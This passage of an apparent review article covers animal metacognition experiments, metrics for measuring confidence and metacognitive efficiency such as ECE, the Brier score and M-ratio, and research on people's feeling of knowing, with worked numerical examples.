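The model had more trouble with memory tests. It treats forgetting as a gradual blurring of the animal's impression of what it saw. In simulations, longer waits first increased opting out and then reduced it, because a badly blurred impression often lands at one extreme, where one answer looks safe. Hampton's monkeys, by contrast, declined more tests as the wait grew. The model matched them once the researchers let the simulated animal also learn how much reward it tends to get after each length of wait. On their reading of Hampton's data, one of his two monkeys was no more accurate for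 being able to choose when the waits varied, as if it were judging only by the length of the wait. But timing cannot explain why both monkeys declined more often on trials in which Hampton showed no picture.

The payoff model may also involve more self-assessment than it appears to. In this model, an answer's expected payoff is the full reward, adjusted for risk, times the probability that the answer is right. An animal that compares this payoff with a sure reward is using something very like confidence, even if it has never thought about its own mind.

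### Why a good fit settles little

Some scientists have taken the success of such models as proof that animals lack metacognition. In *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) argue that this inference is mistaken, using about 3,000 trials from a macaque called Murph. Murph classified boxes at 60 levels of density and could opt out of a trial, which brought no reward and moved him on to the next one.

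They first fitted a model like the one above, with one adjustable number for how quickly the strengths fade and another for how strong the opt-out is. It predicted how often Murph made each response with an average error below 0.02. They then fitted a model in which the monkey monitors its uncertainty by setting two boundaries and opting out when a box seems to fall between them. The best boundaries were at about levels 27 and 34, on either side of the true division between levels 30 and 31. Its average error was slightly lower, at 0.014. But when the researchers fitted the boundary model to the strength model's predictions, the average difference was only about 0.001, so the two models were in effect the same.

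In the eight-level example, a monkey with an opt-out strength of 20 skips whatever looks like level 4 or 5. At a strength of 30, it also skips whatever looks like level 3 or 6. Changing the opt-out's strength therefore has the same effect as moving two boundaries together or apart, so we can't tell from the monkey's choices whether it has a strong habit or a cautious standard.

Jozefowiez and colleagues prefer the habit explanation because it requires no new mental faculty. They argue that it could be overturned only by a model with metacognition that fits better than models without it. Smith and colleagues reply that people produce nearly identical curves on some of these tasks and say they opted out because they felt unsure. Explaining the same curve by doubt in people and habit in monkeys requires two mechanisms where one might do. But, as Jozefowiez and colleagues note, if a model without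 metacognition can account for the animals, perhaps it can account for people too. An experiment can distinguish the two explanations by changing something that should affect habit and self-monitoring differently.

### Taking away the feedback

A monkey can learn to avoid middling boxes if it gets a timeout right after misjudging one. Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) therefore withheld all feedback until the end of a block of trials, so that the animals could not easily tell which responses had led to which outcomes. People still opted out sensibly, but only one of two monkeys did.

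*Beyond Stimulus Cues and Reinforcement Signals* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2010) tested people and monkeys on a series of quite different tasks, so that a habit tied to one kind of stimulus would be little help with the next. Participants received feedback only as a summary after each block, in a rearranged order. Both species still declined the hardest trials. The researchers concluded that the monkeys' opt-outs could come from a higher-level process that monitors decisions but need not involve full self-awareness.

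Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied that a simple model of reinforcement learning could account for the main findings. He wrote that the monkeys met the *most difficult* trials only with delayed feedback. This is a narrower claim than that they had no useful feedback, and the eight-level example suggests why the difference matters. In that example, the monkey learned from levels 1 and 8 alone, and its responses are weak at levels 4 and 5 because those boxes look unlike the ones it learned from. Delaying feedback on the hardest trials would not change those responses, because they don't depend on the monkey having failed at those levels.

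Le Pelley's reply shows that the delay does not rule out associative learning. It leaves open whether the monkeys solved the task this way, for the reason Smith and colleagues give about models in general.

Other experiments have made it harder for animals to carry over learned habits. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) adaptively monitor uncertainty* (2010), five macaques faced four kinds of task mixed at random from trial to trial, and four of the animals still opted out sensibly. An associative account would need a separate set of fading strengths for each task. Jozefowiez and colleagues accept that their model might fail where a skill transfers between tasks with nothing perceptual in common, as when Kornell's monkeys transferred their betting from a perceptual task to a memory task. But they warn that such a failure would not prove metacognition, since another simple model might succeed.

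### The button that capuchins ignore

Perhaps macaques treat the opt-out as a third category, for boxes between "sparse" and "dense". Beran, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses*, tested this idea on six capuchins with two density tasks. In one, the monkeys earned a reward for pressing a "middle" button when a box had intermediate density. In the other, boxes were only sparse or dense, and the monkeys could press an unrewarded opt-out button. According to Subias and colleagues, the capuchins used the middle button well but hardly ever opted out, even when errors brought penalties.

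So capuchins can pick out the boxes that cause errors and learn a response to them. If past errors on those boxes were enough to produce opting out, the capuchins should have opted out too. Subias and colleagues add that macaques are probably not using the opt-out as a category button, because capuchins did not use it that way.

This last step is weaker because it uses one species to interpret another. The result also has an associative explanation, since the middle button earned food and the opt-out did not, which should make the middle response stronger. In the eight-level example, lowering the opt-out strength from 20 to 5 would be enough to produce a monkey that never skips. Capuchins also tolerate risk well, as the search task with six stimuli suggested. The comparison does show that seeing a difficult stimulus does not automatically trigger the opt-out, since animals that clearly see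 the difficulty may not use it.

### What a second task disrupts

If the opt-out is a habit like the "sparse" and "dense" responses, anything that disrupts habits should disrupt all three. Smith and others gave macaques a second task while they classified boxes, which left them less memory and attention to spare. According to Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, the extra load disrupted the opt-out far more than it disrupted "sparse" or "dense". They take this to mean that classifying had become nearly automatic but opting out still needed working memory, which holds a small amount of information for immediate use. Similarly, people report far fewer tip-of-the-tongue experiences under a memory load.

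Load reduced opt-outs but left the other responses nearly unchanged, which is the strongest evidence against the simple model. The model can still fit this result if load lowers the opt-out's strength, but it doesn't explain why load would lower only that strength. An associative theorist could propose that the opt-out is less practised than the other responses and so easier to disturb. That is a different claim, which extra training could test.

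Experiments on the brain support the same conclusion. Subias and colleagues describe several in which disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain, impaired monkeys' confidence judgments but not their accuracy at the task. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports this effect from magnetic pulses to one part of the area. When Cai and colleagues disrupted the area, monkeys began to use their own reaction time as a cue to whether they were right. They seem to have fallen back on this outward cue after losing a better source of information. A separate mechanism for confidence need not involve self-awareness, but there would be no reason to expect a separate mechanism if the monkeys relied on a single set of response strengths.

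Magnetic pulses can also disrupt memory. Subias and colleagues describe a study by Washburn and others in which a monkey kept using the opt-out properly after pulses disrupted its memory. The monkey could not have relied on the stimulus or the length of the wait, because the pulses changed neither. This result comes from only one monkey.

### Misplaced confidence

Researchers can also test where confidence comes from by finding something that changes it without changing performance. Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon (2017), whose experiment Subias and colleagues summarise, gave rhesus monkeys a memory test with pictures of high or low contrast. Contrast affected the monkeys' confidence but not their accuracy. People make a similar mistake when they are more confident about things that merely look easy to remember.

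A history of rewards does not obviously predict that the monkeys would bet more on clear pictures. If they succeeded equally often with both kinds of picture, both should have earned the same rewards, and the monkeys should have bet on them equally. But they may have succeeded more often with clear pictures in earlier training and carried that lesson over. The illusion also counts against the idea that the monkeys read the strength of their memory directly. They seem to judge it partly from how a picture looks, which is probably a reasonable guide in most situations. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, treats the mistake, which people also make, as a hint that monkeys and people inherited their way of judging from a common ancestor. This is a reasonable guess, but the habit could also have arisen separately in each because similar cues are useful to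 both.

### Sensing risk without self-knowledge

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts most of these findings but denies that they show metacognition. In 2012, he and J. Brendan Ritchie concluded that mere conditioning cannot explain the evidence as a whole. According to Subias and colleagues, he and Williams later proposed that an animal facing a hard trial appraises how risky each action is. It may also feel anxious and opt out because that option feels less bad. Curiosity could similarly lead an ape to look into a tube. In each case the animal appraises an action or responds to a feeling, and it need not represent the fact that it does not know.

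Much of the evidence against simple habits does not rule out this proposal. Anxiety could carry over from one task to another, it would not depend on immediate feedback, and a memory load might well interfere with weighing risks. Brain experiments do not refute the proposal either, since risk appraisal could depend on its own brain region.

Subias and colleagues clarify the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of metacognition. *Declarative* metacognition requires concepts of mental states, such as the thought "I don't know this". *Procedural* metacognition requires only feelings, such as confidence or doubt, that guide what the animal does. Carruthers questions whether the procedural kind should count as metacognition at all, and denies that a monkey guided by such feelings is having a thought about itself. But if the monkey's anxiety rises when it is likely to be wrong on the present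 trial, and it acts on that anxiety, it is monitoring its uncertainty in the sense that matters for skipping the right trials.

### When would self-monitoring evolve?

Another approach is to ask whether an animal would gain enough from judging its own chances to justify the brain tissue this requires. Watson simulated a population in which each individual makes 100 choices in its lifetime between a task and a guaranteed reward of 1. Success at the task earns a larger reward, *R*, and failure earns nothing. The chance of success varies from choice to choice.

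Each individual inherits two traits. *Metacognition*, from 0 to 1, sets how accurately it estimates its chance of success, and has a cost. *Bias*, from −1 to 1, is added to the estimate, so a high bias makes the individual take the task almost regardless of its chances. An individual takes the task if its biased estimate multiplied by *R* is more than 1. Those that earn more have more offspring, and small random mutations change both traits between generations.

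If the reward is 4 and the average chance of success is a quarter, an animal earns 100 over its lifetime on average whether it always takes the task or never does. In the extreme case where a quarter of the trials are certain to succeed and the rest are impossible, an animal that can tell them apart earns 175. That gain of 75 is well above 20, the largest deduction for full metacognition in Watson's simulations. But if the average chance were three-quarters, always taking the task would earn 300 and perfect judgment only 325.

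As this reasoning predicted, metacognition evolved in the simulations when the chance of success varied a lot, most strongly when the task was hard but very rewarding. When the chance hardly varied, individuals evolved a bias towards taking or avoiding the task without assessing it. On easy, rewarding tasks, moderate levels of both metacognition and bias could evolve, because many combinations of the two earned similar rewards. Watson suggests that capuchins may have a combination like this, with some ability to judge their chances and a strong tendency to go ahead anyway.

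Capuchins' natural diet might then explain their results better than a lack of ability would, but this is speculation. Watson's model cannot show that any real animal has the trait, and it assumes that the opt-out test is a valid measure of metacognition. Watson also notes that the results would probably be the same if individuals estimated the size of the reward instead of their chance of success. Evolution may therefore favour good estimates of what an action will bring, whether or not the animal is judging itself.

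### How far the simple model reaches

Associative learning is enough to explain the results from the dolphin, the first density tasks and Foote and Crystal's rats, because in each case the animal could learn from immediate feedback which stimuli tended to lead to bad outcomes. It is also a plausible explanation for some apes' choices. Subias and colleagues report that when orangutans and gorillas had to choose between hidden food and a sure reward before the memory test began, only one animal in each experiment declined the test when it should have. The others may have taken the sure reward in the ordinary version because no cup attracted them strongly enough.

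The associative explanation accounts much less well for the results on rhesus monkeys' memory. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church report that Basile, Hampton and others tested six alternatives to memory monitoring and found no support for any of them. These included competition between responses, learned cues from the animal's own behaviour, and surprise at an unusual trial, which was one possible explanation of Hampton's results with missing pictures. Together with the effects of a second task, these findings make it more likely than not that rhesus monkeys respond to some internal signal of how well they are doing. The evidence from delayed feedback and the confidence illusion is less decisive, because associative learning could still explain both.

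Whether the response to that signal counts as metacognition depends partly on the definition, and the same question will arise about robots. Hampton's criterion, as Subias and colleagues describe it, is whether the cue is private. Anyone can see a long shuffle or a hesitating hand, but only the monkey has access to the strength of its memory. If a monkey learned through ordinary rewards to opt out when its memory was weak, its behaviour would be both associative and metacognitive by this criterion. None of these experiments can show that an animal meets Perner's stricter criterion of knowing that it is uncertain.

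## How is self-knowledge measured separately from skill and from general confidence?

Researchers can measure how closely a monkey's bets follow its successes without knowing what guides the bets. They need only trials on which the subject both answered and showed some confidence. A person can give a confidence rating, and a monkey can choose between a risky and a safe bet, as Kornell's monkeys did. Skipped trials are less useful because they have no outcome. Turning the results into a score for self-knowledge is harder, because a subject's skill and general level of confidence affect almost every score that researchers have tried.

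### Three people with the same skill

Suppose that on each of 200 trials, Ada, Boris and Clara judge which of two boxes has more dots. The correct answer is "left" on half the trials and "right" on the other half. After each answer, they state the probability that it was correct. Each of them is correct on 150 trials, or 75%.

Ada says 75% every time. Clara says 85% on half of her trials, and 85 of those 100 answers are correct. She says 65% on the rest, and 65 of those are correct. Boris is as good as Clara at sorting his answers, but he says 95% where she would say 85%, and 85% where she would say 65%. If we count the higher of the two ratings as high confidence, the same table describes both Boris and Clara:

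| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 65 |
| Wrong | 15 | 35 |

All of Ada's trials would fall in a single column.

### Comparing stated confidence with success

The simplest measure is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is zero for Ada and Clara, and 0.15 for Boris, whose average rating is 90%. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so someone who swapped Clara's two ratings, saying 65% whenever she would say 85% and vice versa, would also score zero.

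Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by comparing confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence separately:

ECE = Σ (nⱼ/N) × |fⱼ − aⱼ|

Here N is the number of trials, nⱼ is the number at confidence level j, fⱼ is the confidence stated at that level, and aⱼ is the proportion of answers at that level that were correct. Boris's ratings are 10 points too high on half his trials and 20 points too high on the other half, so his ECE is 0.15. The person with the muddled ratings scores 0.20. Ada and Clara both score zero, so ECE does not distinguish between them.

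The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

The outcome oᵢ is 1 if answer i was correct and 0 if it was wrong, so a lower score is better. Clara scores 0.1775, Ada 0.1875 and Boris 0.2025. Boris comes out worse than Ada, even though his ratings contain information about individual answers and hers contain none. The reason becomes clear when we split the score into three parts, as Fleming and Lau describe:

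Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (nⱼ/N) × (fⱼ − aⱼ)². This is ECE with the gaps squared, so zero is the best value. Fleming and Lau call it calibration.
- Resolution = Σ (nⱼ/N) × (aⱼ − a)², where a is the subject's overall accuracy. It is large when the success rate differs a lot from one confidence level to another.
- Uncertainty = a × (1 − a). It depends only on accuracy.

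Uncertainty is 0.1875 for all three people. Boris and Clara both have a resolution of 0.01, which lowers their scores, while Ada's is zero. But Boris's overconfidence adds 0.025 to his score, which more than cancels the benefit of sorting his answers well. A researcher who looked only at the total would rank Ada above Boris, even though a simple correction could repair his ratings but not hers.

### Measuring how well ratings separate right from wrong

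Psychologists call the first-order task "type 1" and the judgment of one's own answers "type 2". The type 2 hit rate is the proportion of correct answers that received high confidence, and the type 2 false alarm rate is the proportion of errors that did. For Boris and Clara, the hit rate is 85/150, or 57%, and the false alarm rate is 15/50, or 30%.

With more than two levels of confidence, there are several places to draw the line between high and low. A researcher can calculate both rates for each place and plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate. The resulting curve is the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC), and the area under it, AUROC2, measures metacognitive sensitivity. When there is only one line to draw, the area is:

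AUROC2 = (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2

This gives an AUROC2 of 0.63 for Boris and Clara. For Clara, that is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. Ada's ratings always tie, so she scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Boris's inflated ratings don't affect his score because only their order matters. AUROC2 detects Ada's weakness but not Boris's, the opposite of ECE.

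### Signal detection theory

Separating self-knowledge from skill requires a measure of skill that does not depend on a preference for one answer. Signal detection theory provides one. It assumes that each trial produces an impression in the subject's mind, represented by a number x, which is positive when the impression favours the right-hand box and negative when it favours the left. Because perception is noisy, the same boxes can produce different impressions on different trials.

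The standard version of the theory assumes that the impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred at +d'/2 when the right box has more dots and at −d'/2 when the left box does. The distance between the two centres, d' (pronounced "d prime"), measures skill. If d' is zero, the two kinds of trial feel the same and the subject can only guess. The subject answers "right" when the impression, x, exceeds a criterion, c.

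We can recover both numbers from the subject's answers. The hit rate (HR) is how often the subject answers "right" when the right box has more, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is how often the subject answers "right" when the left box has more:

d' = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it. For example, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.25) is −0.67. If Ada, Boris and Clara make as many mistakes on left trials as on right ones, each has a hit rate of 75%, a false alarm rate of 25%, a d' of 1.35 and a criterion of zero. Someone with the same d' but a criterion of 0.5, which means they are reluctant to answer "right", would have a hit rate of 57% and a false alarm rate of 12%. They would be correct on only 72% of trials, despite seeing the dots equally well. According to Maniscalco and Lau (2014),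 in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, the theory's predictions about how the two rates change together fit the results of many kinds of experiment.

Fleming and Lau explain why self-knowledge can't be measured by putting the type 2 rates into the formula for d'. If the impressions on left and right trials follow bell curves of equal width, the impressions behind correct and wrong answers cannot, so the formula no longer separates sensitivity from bias.

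### Meta-d' and M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed comparing the subject with an ideal observer, which bases its confidence on the same impression as its answer and gives high confidence whenever x is far enough from the criterion. An ideal observer with Clara's d' of 1.35 that gave high confidence to 57% of its correct answers would give it to about 25% of its errors. Clara gave it to 30% of her errors, so her ratings separate correct answers from errors less well than her skill allows.

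Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence data we actually observed. In Clara's case we can find it from two equations, in which m is meta-d' and k is how far an impression must be from the criterion to earn high confidence:

type 2 hit rate = Φ(m/2 − k) / Φ(m/2)

type 2 false alarm rate = Φ(−m/2 − k) / Φ(−m/2)

Φ(y) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below y. In the first equation, the denominator is how often the ideal observer is correct, and the numerator is how often it is both correct and highly confident. The second equation does the same for errors. The equations give Clara's rates of 57% and 30% when m is 1.12 and k is 0.80. If there are more levels of confidence, or the person tested prefers one answer, a computer searches for the values that fit best.

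The usual measure of metacognitive efficiency is the M-ratio, which is meta-d' divided by d'. Clara's is 1.12/1.35, or 0.83, which is traditionally taken to mean that her ratings use 83% of the information available for her answers. Boris's M-ratio is the same.

Ada's meta-d' can't be estimated because she gave every answer the same confidence rating, and an ideal observer with any d' could do the same. If she had switched between 74% and 76% at random, her meta-d' would have been about zero. With constant ratings, we can't tell whether she has no sense of which answers are correct or has one and doesn't report it.

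| | Ada | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.2025 | 0.1775 |
| AUROC2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| M-ratio | no estimate | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Only the Brier score gives all three people different values, and its ranking of them depends on how much one minds overconfidence. To find out what is wrong with a subject's confidence, a researcher needs one measure of calibration and one of sensitivity or efficiency.

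### What happens when a subject becomes more cautious

Suppose Clara repeats the experiment and reports high confidence only for her strongest impressions. She now reports it for 46 of her 150 correct answers and 5 of her 50 errors. Her judgment is as good as before, and her meta-d' is still about 1.12.

Two older measures, gamma and phi, change. Gamma, long popular in memory research, takes pairs of trials that received different ratings, one answered correctly and the other wrongly. It is the number of pairs in which the correct answer had the higher rating minus the number in which the wrong answer did, divided by the total number of these pairs. Clara's gamma rises from 0.51 to 0.60. Phi, the correlation between being correct and being confident, falls from 0.23 to 0.21. A researcher would therefore conclude that Clara had become a better judge of herself if they used gamma, but a slightly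 worse one if they used phi. AUROC2 also falls, from 0.63 to 0.60. In theory a complete ROC curve does not depend on caution, but two ratings give only one point on the curve, and the calculated area depends on where that point is.

### What goes wrong when subjects differ in skill

Dora does the same task and gets 180 of the 200 trials right. She gives high confidence to 110 of her correct answers and 5 of her 20 errors. Her AUROC2 is 0.68, higher than Clara's 0.63, so she looks like the better judge of her own answers. But her d' is 2.56 and her meta-d' is only about 1.54, which makes her M-ratio 0.60. Someone with her eyesight should separate right answers from wrong ones much better than she does.

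Whether Dora or Clara is better depends on the question. Someone deciding which of the pair's answers to trust will get more help from Dora's ratings. A psychologist testing whether a brain injury damages self-monitoring should use M-ratio, because the injury may also have made the patients worse at the task, which alone would lower their AUROC2. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) found the same kind of reversal between two language models on different tasks.

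*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* warns that skill can also make people appear to have a general talent for judging themselves. If some people are good at both seeing and remembering, their AUROC2 will tend to be high on both kinds of task. Skill improves the Brier score too. Someone who is correct 95% of the time and always says 95% scores 0.0475, far better than Clara, even though their confidence never distinguishes errors from correct answers.

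Subtracting d' from meta-d', instead of dividing, does not separate self-knowledge from skill. Guggenmos (2021, *Measuring metacognitive performance*) gives the example of someone who picks confidence ratings at random. Their meta-d' is about zero whatever their skill, so the difference is about −d', and they appear worse at judging themselves the better they are at the task. Dividing gives them an M-ratio of about zero at every level of skill.

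### Rahnev's comparison of 17 measures

Researchers chose M-ratio largely because of its mathematical properties, and few had checked whether it behaved as expected on real data. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets from experiments in which people made two-choice visual judgments and rated their confidence. Five of the measures were AUROC2, gamma, phi, meta-d' and the difference in average confidence between correct answers and errors. He corrected each of these for skill in two ways, by division and by subtraction, which gave ten more. The last two, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, come from models of how people form confidence. Meta-noise estimates how much random error affects a person's ratings but not their answers.

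He first checked that the measures respond to self-knowledge. In a few trials, he made the confidence ratings worse by lowering them a point when the answer was correct and raising them a point when it was wrong. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, average meta-d' dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of trials, and to 0.72 when he altered 6%. Meta-uncertainty was noticeably less precise than the others, meaning its drop was small compared with its ordinary fluctuations.

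To test the effect of skill, he compared scores on easy and hard trials in three experiments with 970 people in total. To test the effect of general confidence, he recoded the ratings in two ways, without changing the answers. Merging the two lowest ratings lowered average confidence, and merging the two highest raised it. The table gives the average change, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A perfect measure would have zeros in both columns.

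| Measure | Change when the task is easier | Change when confidence is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 |
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Gamma, divided by its expected value | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Phi, divided by its expected value | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

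The uncorrected measures depend heavily on skill. Dividing removes most of this dependence but slightly overcorrects, and subtracting overcorrects more. Meta-uncertainty looks almost independent of skill, but Rahnev notes that this may be partly because it is noisy, since noise makes any difference look smaller when measured in standard deviations. He also tested whether a preference for one of the two answers mattered and found only weak effects, but the one suitable dataset had only ten people.

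M-ratio is therefore not independent of skill or of confidence bias. Guggenmos reached a similar conclusion about skill from a much larger dataset of 6,912 people, in which M-ratio declined slightly as d' rose and meta-d' minus d' declined about twice as steeply. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* treats the decline in M-ratio as negligible. That is reasonable for a small study, but Guggenmos warns that in very large samples even a weak dependence on skill can give misleading results.

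Rahnev nevertheless recommends M-ratio as the default, because most researchers already use it and no alternative was clearly better. Meta-noise and the corrected versions of gamma and phi did about as well, and every other measure did worse on at least one important test, such as dependence on skill or, for meta-uncertainty, precision. Rahnev helped to develop meta-noise and thinks that measures like it should eventually replace M-ratio, but it required more computation and was available only in Matlab, a commercial program. Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026), in *metasignal*, have since released all 17 measures in Python, which is free. Their recalculation on the same datasets matched Rahnev's results on skill, bias and repeat testing, but only roughly on precision. This confirms his calculations, but it does not show that the results hold for other people and tasks.

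### Does the same person get the same score twice?

If M-ratio measures a lasting trait, a person's score should stay about the same from day to day. Rahnev could test this on only one dataset, in which 70 people did the same task on six days. He used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when each person's score is the same every day. For M-ratio it was 0.16 with 50 trials a day and 0.42 with 400, both of which are poor. Average confidence was much more stable, above 0.86 even with 50 trials. The measures that don't correct for skill were also more stable than M-ratio, possibly because they depend on skill, which was itself fairly stable.

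Scores from the same session agreed far better. Rahnev compared scores from odd- and even-numbered trials, and every measure had a correlation above 0.83 when each half contained 100 trials. Self-monitoring may therefore vary from day to day, or people's rating habits may vary and change the score. Either way, a single session is weak evidence that someone is a good or bad judge of themselves. A study that links M-ratio to something stable, such as the size of a brain region, needs a very large sample.

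M-ratio is much less reliable when the task is hard, because it involves dividing by d' and becomes erratic when the subject is close to guessing. Even among people with at least 400 trials and reasonable skill, Guggenmos found that 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In his simulations, subjects who were correct 60% of the time needed about 1,000 trials to reach a correlation of 0.6 between two sessions, while those who were correct 80% of the time reached about 0.8 with 400 to 600 trials. He recommends an accuracy of about 80%. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person when comparing conditions and at least 400 when comparing people.

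### Easy trials, hard trials and M-ratio

Emil does a version of the dots task in which half the trials are easy and half are hard. He is correct on 85% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. He gives high confidence when the boxes look easy and low confidence when they look hard. His table is identical to Clara's, so his M-ratio is also 0.83, but within each level of difficulty his confidence is the same whether he is right or wrong. Like an animal that skips every trial near the boundary between two categories, he has learned which stimuli are hard.

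Experimenters often compensate for unequal skill with a staircase, a procedure that makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after errors, so that everyone ends up with a similar success rate. Katyal and Fleming note that the varying difficulty can inflate M-ratio. The inflation may also differ between groups. Guggenmos suggests that patients whose concentration fluctuates could cause larger swings in the staircase, and so appear to judge their own performance more accurately than they do. Rahnev advises using a single level of difficulty where possible.

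Rahnev also cautions against reading M-ratio literally. A person whose standard for "high confidence" varies from trial to trial will score below 1 even if no information was lost between the answer and the rating. A value above 1 may come from trials of mixed difficulty or from evidence the person received after answering.

M-ratio is also meant for tasks with two possible answers, unlike recalling a name or gripping a glass. Researchers can label each attempt as a success or a failure and calculate M-ratio anyway, but Servajean and Servajean warn that the assumptions behind meta-d' may then no longer hold. AUROC2 and the Brier score work for any task with a clear outcome. Both depend on skill, however, so a difference in scores between two people, or between a person and a robot, is hard to interpret unless their success rates are similar.

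## How do people judge what they know and what they can do?

A person's M-ratio does not show which cues she bases her confidence on, and a cue that works well for one set of questions may mislead her on another. Psychologists have studied these cues most closely in cases where the person has no answer to rate. For example, someone asked for the name of Tarzan's girlfriend may be unable to recall it but still feel sure that she would recognise it. This is called the feeling of knowing, and in its strongest form the name seems to be on the tip of her tongue.

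### Hart's experiments

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether people's feeling that they know an answer they can't recall is accurate, in two experiments with 22 and 16 people. Participants first tried to answer general-knowledge questions from memory, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they failed, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer, and then they took a multiple-choice test. Their predictions were a fairly good guide to which answers they recognised. Hart concluded that people can monitor what is in their memory even when they cannot retrieve it.

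Researchers have since used this procedure in dozens of experiments. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, describe the judgments as usually better than chance but far from perfect. In one of their experiments, 32 students each answered questions until they had missed 21, then ranked those 21 by how likely they were to recognise the answer. The average gamma between ranking and recognition was 0.29. This means that, ignoring ties, when a student recognised one answer but not another, they had ranked the recognised one higher about 65% of the time.

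Part of the shortfall comes from the multiple-choice test. A student who has never heard of the answer will pick it by luck a quarter of the time, and may do better by ruling out other options. Nelson and colleagues therefore added a test that showed only the correct answer. They flashed it on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, then repeated it with longer flashes until the student could read it. Students needed slightly fewer flashes for answers they had felt they knew. The link was weak, with a gamma of −0.16, but lucky guesses cannot have produced it.

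Hart's procedure can also give participants a clue to the answer. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, points out that experimenters usually ask for a prediction only after a participant gives a wrong answer or none. Suppose someone can't decide whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and says Sydney. If the experimenter then asks whether she would recognise the right answer, she can infer that Sydney is wrong and be almost certain that she would recognise Canberra.

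### Is there an index of memory?

Hart proposed that people have a monitor that checks directly whether an answer is in memory. Koriat compares it to the directory on a computer disk, which lists the files, so the computer can report that one is missing without searching the whole disk. Hart noted that such a monitor would be useful because it would stop people from searching for things they never learned and from relearning things they already know.

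This account explains how someone can be right that she knows a name she can't produce, and why people can tell so quickly that they don't know something. *Our knowledge of our own knowledge* (Koriat, 1995) gives the example of being asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents. Most people can say at once that they don't know it, which would be odd if they had to search through all the numbers they know.

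If the monitor detects the right answer itself, however, wrong answers that come to mind should not affect the feeling of knowing. Koriat once tried to remember who had written a book on thinking, but could come up with only the letters W, N and, less confidently, S. A day later, a friend worked out that the letters pointed to Wason. Koriat knew immediately that this was the wrong author, and once he had put the letters aside, he remembered the right one, McKellar, within minutes. The letters had come from the wrong name, but he could not tell whether his feeling of knowing had come only from Wason or also from McKellar, as Hart's account implies. Experiments can separate these possibilities by changing what comes to mind without changing whether the person knows the answer.

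### Familiar questions

People may also say "no idea" quickly because the question is unfamiliar, without checking for an answer. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) tested this with arithmetic problems that were too hard to solve at a glance. People had to decide quickly whether to recall the answer or work it out. Some problems came up repeatedly, so people learned the answers and chose to recall them more often. Reder and Ritter then showed familiar pairs of numbers with a different operation, as if 18 × 23 had followed many showings of 18 + 23. People often chose to recall these answers too, although they had never learned them and an index of stored answers would have had no entry for them.

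Janet Metcalfe, Bennett Schwartz and Scott Joaquim (1993) found something similar with pairs of words. People learned the pairs and later saw the first word of each as a cue for the second. Some cues had appeared twice, with a different partner each time. When people failed to recall the partner, their feeling of knowing was stronger if they had seen the cue more often, even though the second pairing had not helped them remember the right word.

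Familiarity is usually a sensible cue to whether one knows an answer, because people who have often met the terms of a question have often met the answer too. Engineers use a similar signal when they treat an unfamiliar camera image as a warning that a robot may fail. But someone who follows football closely may feel that she knows who refereed a famous final even though she never learned the name, and a novice who has picked up the vocabulary of a subject can wrongly feel that he knows the subject itself.

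### What comes to mind during the search

Koriat proposed that people search for an answer and judge whether they know it by how much comes to mind and how easily. Part of a name, its first letter or a related fact all count. In his account, people cannot check directly whether this information is correct, so wrong information should also strengthen the feeling of knowing.

To test this, he showed 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second each. After each string, the students named the ink colours of words for about 18 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing the letters. They then reported as many letters as they could remember. They earned a point for each correct letter, but nothing on that trial if any letter was wrong. Finally, they rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of picking the string out of eight options, and then took that recognition test.

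| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

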